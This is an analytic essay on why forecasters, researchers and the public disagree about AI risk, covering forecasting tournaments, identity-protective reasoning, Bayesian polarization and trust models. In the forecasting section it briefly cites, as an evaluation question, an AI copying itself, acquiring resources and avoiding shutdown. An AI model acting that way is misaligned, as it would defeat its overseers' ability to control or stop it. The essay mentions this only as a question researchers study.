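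The project ran through April and May 2023. The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each tried to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

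| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six credited the response of governments and the public to AI, which was growing quickly after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. The project had no comparison group of people who made forecasts without the discussions, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the changes.

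Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organizers produced about 250 ideas and tested 33. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 points to 21.48, about 5 per cent.

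This number is so small partly because a forecast already takes into account what the forecaster might learn later. Suppose someone whose estimate is 25 per cent sees a 20 per cent chance of a reassuring discovery that would lower it to 6.2 per cent. Their estimate without the discovery must then be 29.7 per cent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. If someone at 0.1 per cent saw more than a one-in-ten chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1 per cent, their estimate should already be higher. A single question with a large expected effect on the gap would be surprising, since people who knew of one would probably already disagree less.

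The two groups also wanted different evidence. For the concerned participants, the questions most likely to change their minds were mostly about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. For the sceptics, they were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Research that reassured one group could therefore leave the other's views unchanged.

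### Why the two sides stayed apart

Ignorance of the other side's arguments is a poor explanation for the disagreement among these 22 people. At the end of the project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had written for itself. Sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and concerned participants argued that survival would require many things to go right. The concerned group's list included the sceptics' argument, but a reader of the report pointed out that the sceptics' list left out the concerned group's. Some participants also thought that the other side had misunderstood them.

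Group loyalty may have played a part. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. People might follow their peers to keep their standing in the group (identity-protective reasoning) or because they trust their peers to recognize good evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think trust is more likely the reason, but they did not test this.

Dislike does not seem to explain why the groups continued to disagree. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the 11 concerned participants felt the same about the sceptics. Three concerned participants and one sceptic were dissatisfied. Moderators stepped in a few times when discussions became combative. The project shows that people can disagree very widely without much hostility, but it does not show that this is usual, because the organizers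 picked people who seemed collaborative and paid them for their time.

Rosenberg and colleagues give more weight to differences in worldview. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the observation that a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. Much of their disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent for sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Their estimates of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being, were much closer,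 at 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for sceptics.

Concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary objected that this counts as a worldview only if they reason the same way about other subjects, and that otherwise it could be special pleading for a favourite idea. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because precedent favours the other side. The project covered only AI, so it cannot settle which reader is right.

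People who disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe may disagree less about policy. Many sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high, and one argued that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25 per cent chance.

The lack of conversion also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said neither had, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer.

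### Forecasts as AI has advanced

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall and had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated it more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They had expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. These results count against the assumption that AI would advance slowly, but they do not test whether a very capable AI would kill people.

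Superforecasters have since moved closer to experts on how much AI will matter. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public every month. That summer, panelists rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is 8 and the rise of humans is 10, and many rated it again the following spring. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

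Both groups also take smaller disasters seriously. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median superforecaster said 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent.

Experts thought AI was more likely to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period if the technology advances quickly. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if it can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Some disagreement about catastrophe may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will advance. Panelists also disagreed about whether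 smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time.

These numbers do not suggest that experts have become more alarmed. AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent, slightly above even the fast-progress figure. But the panels contained different people, and the 2022 forecast did not assume any particular speed of AI progress. Researchers would have to be surveyed again to show whether their own estimates of extinction risk have changed.

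### Ethics and safety as separate networks

AI ethics and AI safety researchers disagree more about priorities than about how likely catastrophe is. Critics of safety research complain that it distracts from present harms. Roytburg and Miller describe an opposing complaint from critics of ethics research, who argue that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes in how engineers design and train a model.

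Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field, whereas random pairing would have produced about half. This is a measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. But the figure seems to leave out the many authors who used both fields' vocabulary. The separate rates for safety authors (73.5 per cent) and ethics authors (68.2 per cent) fit the overall rate if, of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 joined one of each, which leaves no links for the mixed authors. Counting them would probably make the fields look less separate.

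Roytburg and Miller also report that a few papers account for most of the links between the fields, but their detailed results concern authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Prolific authors connect almost any two groups in this network, so their importance is weak evidence of a special divide.

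The evidence from co-authorship distances is also mixed. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, fewer than the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were shuffled. But such chains connected only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were slightly less likely to be connected to each other than to safety researchers.

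These measures don't show how the two groups feel about each other, since people also tend to co-author papers with colleagues from their own departments, conferences and funding programmes. Some ethics and safety researchers have insulted each other in public. Researchers would have to survey typical members of both fields to find out whether they share that hostility, perhaps with a feeling thermometer like the one political scientists use to measure attitudes towards parties.

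## Reasoning that protects a group identity

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School developed an influential theory of identity-protective reasoning. He argues that such reasoning keeps Americans divided over climate change, nuclear power and gun control even though good evidence is easy to find.

### Why it can pay to be wrong

Kahan starts from the premise that one person's opinion about a large risk has little effect on that risk. Someone who wrongly dismisses climate change may vote and shop a little differently, but those choices will barely change the climate.

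A person's opinions can greatly affect how friends and colleagues treat them. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, imagine a worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who tells his co-workers that climate change makes him anxious, and an English professor in Boston who tells hers that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Their colleagues might shun them. People who break with their group can also lose its trust, their reputation and job opportunities.

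A person therefore loses almost nothing by being wrong about the climate but may lose a lot by disagreeing with their group, so it is in their interest to reason towards the group's view. Kahan thinks people do this unconsciously, by looking for information that supports their group and giving it more credit. He calls this "expressively rational" because it serves a person's interest in showing where they belong, even when it leads to false beliefs.

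If everyone reasons this way, a society takes longer to recognize dangers that threaten all its members. No individual can fix this by changing their own mind, since they would face their group's disapproval and the danger would remain. Kahan compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding another animal to a shared pasture, but the combined herds eventually ruin it.

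Kahan also thinks the problem is rare. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, point out that Americans do not divide over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phone radiation is a health risk. Most people understand little of the science behind those questions, but they do well by listening to people they trust who know more. The trouble starts when accepting or denying a factual claim becomes a sign of which group a person belongs to.

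A simpler explanation is that people disagree because they know too little science and rely on quick intuition. Either explanation could account for a divided public, but they predict different things about the people who reason best. If ignorance is the problem, the best-informed members of opposing groups should disagree least. If people are protecting an identity, the most skilled reasoners should disagree most, because they have the same motive as everyone else and are better at finding support for their group's view and explaining away evidence against it.

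### Science literacy and climate change

In the 2012 study, 1,540 American adults rated the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10. They also answered basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and worked on 14 problems that measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. One problem was to find the price of a ball if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, though 10 cents is tempting.

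Kahan and colleagues grouped people by values instead of party. Those they call hierarchical individualists respect established social ranks and dislike collective interference with individuals' decisions. Egalitarian communitarians want less inequality and more collective responsibility for people's needs. On average, hierarchical individualists rated the risk from climate change at 3.15, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4.

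Across the whole sample, people who knew more science were very slightly less worried (a correlation of −0.05), as were people who were better with numbers (−0.09). But on a combined measure of science literacy and numeracy, higher scores went with more worry among egalitarian communitarians (0.08) and less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between the two groups over nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

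The correlations run in the directions Kahan predicted, but they are tiny. Science literacy and numeracy accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in worry within one group and about 1.4 per cent within the other, whereas the two groups' averages were more than 4 points apart. A survey also cannot show why the gap widened. People who know more science may, for example, follow public debate more closely and so hear more of their own side's arguments. Kahan and colleagues accepted that their interpretation needed experiments.

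### The skin cream and the gun ban

In the 2017 paper, Kahan and colleagues report an experiment they ran four years earlier with 1,111 American adults. Some participants read about an invented study of a new cream for skin rashes. They learned that rashes sometimes get better or worse without treatment, and then saw the results. *Conditional probability experiment*, a classroom exercise based on the study, lists the numbers with their totals.

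| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who did not. The answer requires comparing two proportions. Cream users did worse, as 223 out of 298 improved (74.8 per cent), compared with 107 out of 128 non-users (83.6 per cent).

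Most people take one of two shortcuts, and the researchers chose the numbers so that both give the wrong answer. Some people compare 223 with 75 and see that most cream users improved, but they ignore those who improved without the cream. Others compare 223 with 107 and ignore that more than twice as many people used the cream as did not. Across all versions of the problem, 59 per cent of participants got it wrong, which is worse than chance.

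A second version swapped the column headings, so the same numbers showed that the cream worked. In two more versions, the rows separated cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns from cities that had not, and the columns gave the number of cities where crime fell or rose. Each participant saw one of the four versions.

Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans did about equally well on the skin cream problem, and numeracy helped both. Three-quarters of those in the top tenth for numeracy answered it correctly. Only 57 per cent of the top tenth answered the gun problem correctly, and answers to it depended on politics. The next table compares more numerate people (seven of nine test questions right) with less numerate people (three right). It shows a statistical model's estimates of how many percentage points more likely the more numerate were to answer the gun problem correctly,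 with the 95 per cent margin of error in brackets.

| Correct answer | Liberal Democrats | Conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime fell with the ban | 32 (±20) | 3 (±16) |
| Crime rose with the ban | 11 (±20) | 21 (±16) |

Numeracy clearly helped people find the correct answer only when that answer suited their politics, which widened the political gap. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their side than when it contradicted their side. Among more numerate people, the difference was 45 points.

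Kahan and colleagues think people stop early when a shortcut gives them the answer they want, and look harder when it gives an unwelcome one. People who are good with numbers then find the mistake. The less numerate have the same motive but more often miss it. The less numerate were evidently not just giving their party's answer without looking at the table, because then they would have done as well as the more numerate whenever the correct answer suited them.

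In the experiment, more numerate people did no worse than less numerate people on any version of the gun problem, but they gained less from their skill when the answer was unwelcome. Popular accounts sometimes wrongly claim that politics makes people with strong mathematical skills worse at mathematics than everyone else. The central finding, a 20-point widening of the gap, is also imprecise. Its margin of error is 16 points, so the true widening could be as small as 4 points.

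The researchers were surprised to find that a person with average politics and average numeracy was 26 points more likely to answer the gun problem correctly when the data showed crime rising with the ban. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political outlooks expected such bans not to work. If so, expectations can affect how people read a table even when party loyalty plays no part, and critics have used the same point against Kahan's theory.

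### Nanotechnology as a precedent for AI

Americans had argued about guns and climate change for years before these studies, so an earlier experiment by Kahan's research group is a closer match for a new technology. It concerned nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, which few people claimed to know much about. Polls had found that those who did were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks, so some observers had concluded that support would grow as people learned more. This idea is called the familiarity hypothesis.

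The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* reports a test of this idea on about 1,850 people. Some received no information, and others read a balanced account of the possible risks and benefits. The account polarized readers without making them more favourable to nanotechnology as a group. Compared with people who had read nothing, hierarchical individualists who read it were more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks, and egalitarian communitarians were more likely to think the opposite. Liberals and conservatives also divided, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*.

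The researchers concluded that familiarity had not made people favourable. Some people had probably both read about nanotechnology and approved of it because they liked technology in general. The same liking may explain why heavy users of AI in the Annenberg survey were more hopeful about it than non-users. The nanotechnology result is therefore a reason to doubt that opposition will fade as more people use AI.

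AI will not necessarily divide the public. John Gastil, a member of the research team, expected that attitudes to nanotechnology might split as it became more prominent, as attitudes to nuclear power and climate change had. But nanotechnology never became an election issue on the scale of either. People in an experiment can become divided after reading a balanced account of a subject that hardly anyone argues about elsewhere.

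The experiment also fits Kahan's argument less closely than the later ones do. No group position on nanotechnology existed yet, so readers did not risk losing friends over their views. They were probably applying their general attitudes towards industry and risk. Those attitudes would make egalitarians, who lean Democratic, more worried about AI from the start, yet Pew found Republicans more concerned than Democrats in both 2021 and 2023. Values and party overlap only modestly, so this result is not decisive, but it suggests that values alone do not determine which party comes to fear a technology.

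### Attempts to repeat the numeracy result

The finding that skilled reasoners polarize more attracted the most attention, and other researchers soon tried to repeat it. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people read political data in a biased way, but did not find that more numerate people were more biased. Kahan objected that this was not a failed replication, because the new study differed too much from his in its number of participants and in how widely they varied in numeracy and ideology (quoted in *Failure of failure to replicate*, 2018). A guest article published by the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) added that Ballarini and Sloman had been testing a way to reduce bias, and questioned whether their study was a convincing replication.

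This objection is fair when samples are small, because detecting a difference between two gaps takes many more people than detecting one gap. Persson and colleagues (2021) largely avoided the problem by testing 3,000 people. They also preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their plans before carrying it out. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, report that Persson and colleagues found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the effect of ideology.

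Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) answer Kahan most directly, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They list one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced the numeracy effect, six that did not, and three with mixed results, including Persson and colleagues. Kahan had argued that replications might fail because they used small samples of people who were easy to recruit. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a panel recruited at random to represent the American population, which one of the original authors had agreed was representative enough. Their 2,355 participants each saw a table about one of five issues (gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes), with the same numbers as in the original experiment.

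Participants in the study were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, which confirmed that identity matters. But numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the political effect was about 19 points among people below the median for numeracy and about 2 points among those above it. Kahan found the reverse, but only about 470 people saw the gun table, and the difference between the two groups could be chance.

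These results suggest that people read data somewhat more accurately when it favours their side, as Kahan's theory holds, but his claim that the cleverest partisans are the most biased has weak support. That claim matters in disputes such as the one over AI because it gives people an easy reason to dismiss a well-informed opponent as merely good at rationalizing.

### Identity or prior belief

A second criticism would apply even if every replication had succeeded. Druckman and McGrath (2019) and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that common experiments on politically motivated reasoning cannot separate the wish to protect an identity from the influence of what people already believe. Researchers can randomize which table a person sees but not the person's party, and Democrats and Republicans already differ in their beliefs about guns as well as their loyalties.

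Prior beliefs alone could produce Kahan's pattern. Suppose a woman has read several studies and concluded that handgun bans reduce crime. If a glance at the table suggests that crime rose, she checks the numbers again and finds her mistake, but if it suggests that crime fell, she sees no reason to check. An accountant who rechecks only the totals that look wrong does the same without defending any group. A more numerate woman would find more of her mistakes when she checked, so numeracy would again help mainly when the correct answer was the expected one.

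She still makes an error in the second case, because the question is about what the table shows and not about whether bans work. But the explanation affects what might change her mind. Someone who relies on earlier evidence should move as good new evidence accumulates. Someone who is protecting a friendship or a reputation may not move until the belief stops marking membership in the group. (People who trust different sources can also move apart on the same evidence without wanting any particular answer.)

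*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) quotes Kahan's reply that a person's wish to hold beliefs that fit her identity causes both her prior belief and her reading of new evidence. The prior and the reading will then be correlated even if the prior has no influence on the reading. On this view, a researcher who statistically removes the effect of prior belief also removes part of the effect of identity.

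The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any influence of prior belief can then count as an indirect influence of identity. Stagnaro and colleagues offer some evidence that identity does more than shape prior beliefs. After they controlled for prior beliefs about the issue, participants were still 8.1 points more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, down from 9.3 without that control. They were 6.1 points more accurate when the correct answer fitted their prior beliefs. Some of the remaining political effect may still reflect prior beliefs the survey missed, because one or two questions can measure a person's views on guns or taxes only roughly.

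Other studies suggest that prior beliefs, rather than party loyalty, lead people to misread data. In the last week of October 2020, just before the presidential election, Maguire and colleagues showed Americans tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had endorsed as a treatment for COVID-19. The parties disagreed sharply about the pandemic at the time, but Democrats and Republicans were about equally accurate on every version of the tables. Expectations did have a large effect on how participants read another table, which the researchers had meant to be neutral. Regardless of what the numbers showed, 86 per cent concluded that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 than with influenza. Parties can evidently hold opposite views of a subject without misreading the same numbers about it, so in such cases their disagreement must have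 another source, such as the news they follow.

Yu and Opfer gave 1,000 American adults the original skin cream and gun problems. Numeracy did not increase the effect of political outlook, but it did increase the effect of prior attitude on both problems. Since skin cream is not a partisan issue, Yu and Opfer conclude that people were defending their beliefs rather than their political identities.

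However, their participants did better on the skin cream problem when the data contradicted their expectations (61 per cent correct) than when the data confirmed them (37 per cent). A simple tendency to see what one expects would produce the opposite. Participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and slightly under half of all first answers were correct, so many participants may have been guessing or using a shortcut. The study is better evidence against a strong numeracy effect than for any particular alternative.

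The difficulty of the problem may matter as much as anyone's motives. Yu and Opfer showed some participants the same data as shaded number lines, which make the proportions visible. Accuracy rose from 43 to 56 per cent, by about as much for political questions as for neutral ones. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, found that ideological bias fell significantly when they simplified a numerical problem. If bias depends partly on confusion, it should be stronger where evidence is hard to interpret. The evidence on catastrophic risk from AI is harder to interpret than four numbers in a table, and there is no known correct answer to check an interpretation against.

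### What this means for AI

Kahan's theory applies only where beliefs have come to signal group membership. Worry about AI hardly did so among the American public in late 2025, but it may have come closer by September 2026, as the political gap widened. The gap could also have grown because people heard different things from leaders and media they trust, so it is not evidence of identity-protective reasoning on its own.

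To test the prediction about skilled reasoners, researchers would have to measure the gap between the parties separately among people who know more and people who know less. The Wisconsin survey found no difference in average worry by education, but this is compatible with either theory, because worry could rise with education in one party and fall in the other, leaving the average unchanged. Something similar happened in the 2012 climate survey, where the overall correlations were close to zero.

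Kahan's reasoning transfers less easily to people who work on AI. An ordinary voter's opinion will not alter how dangerous AI is, but a senior researcher's opinion might affect what a company builds or releases, which gives the researcher more reason to be accurate. The researcher also has more reason to conform, since colleagues, employers and funders may all share one view. The theory does not predict which would have more influence. In Field's survey, researchers who knew more safety terms were more worried, but the survey did not test whether knowledge pushed rival camps further apart.

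*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment, registered in August 2026, that deals directly with AI and identity. The plan was to recruit 600 to 800 people online. Participants first say what consequences they expect from AI. A computer then randomly assigns them to reflect on an economic or a cultural group they identify with, or to skip this step. Everyone then answers the same questions about AI policy, which cover economic inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, and divides $100 among four organizations that deal with different economic and social consequences.

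This design avoids part of the problem with the gun experiments. Wang cannot assign people an identity either, but can randomly vary which identity they have in mind. Because everyone reports their expectations before the random assignment, the three groups should start with similar beliefs on average. If the groups then divide the money differently, prior beliefs are unlikely to be the reason.

The experiment was due to end on 1 November 2026, and its registry entry, last updated in September, lists no results. Even clear results would not test Kahan's main claim about AI. Thinking about their economic group might lead people to give more to job retraining because jobs then seem more important, without changing how they judge evidence about AI.

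The planned sample may also be too small. Identity may push people in opposite directions, so the most informative comparison is whether the same reflection exercise affects opposing groups differently. With 600 to 800 participants, Wang expects an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference only if it is at least about half a standard deviation. Stagnaro and colleagues found a political effect of 9.3 points on a right-or-wrong question, which is about 0.19 standard deviations. If identity has a similar-sized effect on opinions about AI, the trial would probably miss it.

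## How people who trust different sources diverge on the same evidence

Most people learn about AI risk from others, so they have to judge both the claims and the people making them. Two people who start with the same opinion and have no group loyalty at stake can therefore hear the same news and shift their opinions in opposite directions if they trust different sources.

### A warning that moves two people apart

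Under Bayes' rule, a person updates their odds on a claim by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Two people can move in opposite directions on the same evidence without either making an error of logic. Suppose Ana and Ben both give even odds that a new AI model is dangerous, and its maker then warns that it is. Ana thinks the company would issue such a warning with probability 0.8 if the model is dangerous and 0.2 if it isn't. Her likelihood ratio is 4, so her probability that the model is dangerous rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Ben suspects the warning is marketing. He thinks a company with a harmless model gains most from making it sound powerful, while a company with a dangerous one would rather keep regulators away. He therefore puts the probability of a warning at 0.4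 if the model is dangerous and 0.6 if it isn't. His likelihood ratio is two-thirds, so his probability that the model is dangerous falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

If Ben thought the company equally likely to warn whether or not the model is dangerous, he would ignore the warning and stay at 0.5. He moves down because he thinks the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger. For the same reason, he should become more worried if the company says nothing. He gives silence a probability of 0.6 if the model is dangerous and 0.4 if it isn't, so silence should raise his probability of danger to 0.6. If both a warning and silence would reassure him, he is not following Bayes' rule.

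### When opposite updating is rational

Many psychologists have treated it as irrational for two people to move further apart on the same evidence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that this can be rational when some further factor affects what the evidence means and the two people disagree about that factor. For example, two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game may agree that white is winning but draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player because they disagree about who is playing white. But if two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they must move in the same direction, however different their starting beliefs.

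For Ana and Ben, the further factor could be the company's honesty. Suppose they agree that an honest company would warn with probability 0.9 if its model is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe, and that a publicity-seeking company would warn with probability 0.3 if its model is dangerous and 0.7 if it is safe. They disagree only about whether this company is honest. Ana thinks the chance is five in six, and Ben thinks it is one in six. These figures produce the probabilities they started with (for Ana, if the model is dangerous, 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.8).

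Jern and colleagues used the same approach to reinterpret a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not, and both groups became more convinced of their original view. In Jern and colleagues' example, studies usually find the truth when most experts are right but are equally likely to go either way when most experts are wrong, so mixed results suggest that the experts are wrong. A supporter who believes that most experts oppose her view should then become more confident, and so should an opponent who believes the same about his. With their illustrative numbers, the supporter's confidence that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80 to about 88 per cent, and the opponent's falls from 20 to about 12 per cent. They do not claim that the participants reasoned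 this way, only that the experiment cannot rule it out.

Jern and colleagues also ran an experiment, with 417 people and no political content. Participants saw a chart of how common four diseases were, judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the chart gave them good reason to dismiss one of the results as a mistake. Among participants who were also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent became more certain of their first judgment in that condition, compared with 22 per cent in a control condition. But among participants who weren't asked that question, the most common response in the same condition was to become less certain. The researchers call this "qualified support" for their account. The experiment shows that ordinary people sometimes polarize for good reasons, but not how often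 they do so in real disputes.

### Distrust of climate scientists

In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), the philosophers of science O'Connor and Weatherall cite an experiment on climate change by Cook and Lewandowsky (2016). Some of its 325 American and 400 Australian participants read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Among Australians, the message increased acceptance of human-caused warming most in supporters of free markets. But among the Americans who supported free markets most strongly, those who read the message were less accepting than those who did not.

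Cook and Lewandowsky then worked out which expectations would make these responses rational. In the best fit for the American sample, people who distrusted climate scientists gave a probability of 0.84 that the scientists would agree even if humans were not causing warming. In the Australian sample, the probability was 0.48. Distrustful Americans may have expected scientists to collude or copy each other, much as Ben expects companies to exaggerate.

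However, nobody asked the participants for these probabilities. The model also implies that distrustful Americans gave less than a 5 per cent chance that scientists would agree if humans were causing warming, which is hard to believe of anyone. The backfire involved few people, and the difference between the two countries in the message's effect on acceptance fell just short of statistical significance. The study shows that distrust could produce such a backfire, but it is weak evidence that distrust did so here.

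### How a community can split permanently

Disagreement can also cause distrust. O'Connor and Weatherall began with Lyme disease. Doctors disagree about whether the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and whether long courses help. Both camps want to help patients and can read the same studies, but one camp sees the other as quacks, and the other sees the first as serving industry.

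In their computer model, scientists choose between two actions. They know that action A succeeds half the time and that action B is either slightly better or slightly worse. B is in fact better. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. In each round, those above 0.5 try B several times and share the results with everyone, while the rest choose A, which produces no new evidence. If the scientists trust each other's results completely, they always end up agreeing, usually that B is better. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), which extends the model, reports the same outcome under full trust.

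O'Connor and Weatherall then made trust depend on agreement. Suppose Ian reports some evidence E to Jill. Jill updates her belief in the hypothesis H, that B is better, with a rule devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for uncertain evidence:

P′(H) = P(H | E) × P′(E) + P(H | not E) × P′(not E)

P is Jill's probability before the report and P′ is her probability after it. She works out what she would believe if the evidence were real and what she would believe if it were not, and averages the two according to how far she believes Ian. The model sets that degree of belief as follows:

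P′(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

Here d is the distance between Ian's and Jill's beliefs, and m is how quickly trust falls as that distance grows. When d × m reaches 1, P′(E) equals P(E), so Ian's report has no effect on Jill. In a version with stronger distrust, d × m can exceed 1, and Jill then moves away from whatever Ian's evidence supports.

Suppose Jill's belief is 0.5 and Ian's is 0.9, so d is 0.4. Ian reports a result that Jill would expect with probability 0.8 if B is better and 0.2 if it is worse, the same figures Ana used for the company's warning.

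| How quickly trust falls (m) | Jill's probability that the evidence is real | Jill's new belief that B is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full trust) | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 3, ignoring distant colleagues | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 3, harsher version | 0.4 | 0.44 |

A community splits permanently when some members are more than 99% certain that B is better, the others prefer A, and d × m is at least 1 between every doubter and every believer. The doubters then learn nothing from the believers and never test B themselves. Since d cannot exceed 1, a lasting split requires m above 1. At m = 1 everyone eventually agrees, but it takes two to three times as long as with full trust.

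Small differences in belief can grow into a split. In one example, a scientist whose belief is 0.6 tests B and gets a good result, which raises her belief to 0.88 but a colleague's only from 0.3 to 0.45. The gap between them widens from 0.3 to 0.43, so the colleague will give her next result less weight. Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, about half of the simulated communities split, 40 per cent agreed on the truth and 10 per cent agreed on the wrong answer. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because the results depend on the settings and a single holdout counts as a split. But the simulations show that a community can divide even though all its members are honest, want the truth and see the same data.

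The model only partly fits the dispute over AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the two sides' median forecasts of catastrophe started about 25 percentage points apart, so m would have to be about 4 before either side ignored the other completely. The model's scientists can test B as often as they like, but nobody can repeatedly test whether AI causes human extinction. The two sides could therefore keep disagreeing because they lack decisive evidence, even if they trust each other considerably.

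### A warning about ChatGPT's politics

To test whether distrust changes how real people respond to arguments, researchers have to vary trust at random rather than rely on simulations. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants discussed the belief over three rounds with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

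Before the conversation, one group saw no message and another read that AI systems in general may be biased. In the other two groups, Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data favoured Democrats, and Democrats read that it favoured Republicans. One of these two groups got a stronger warning, which added true facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him beside Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

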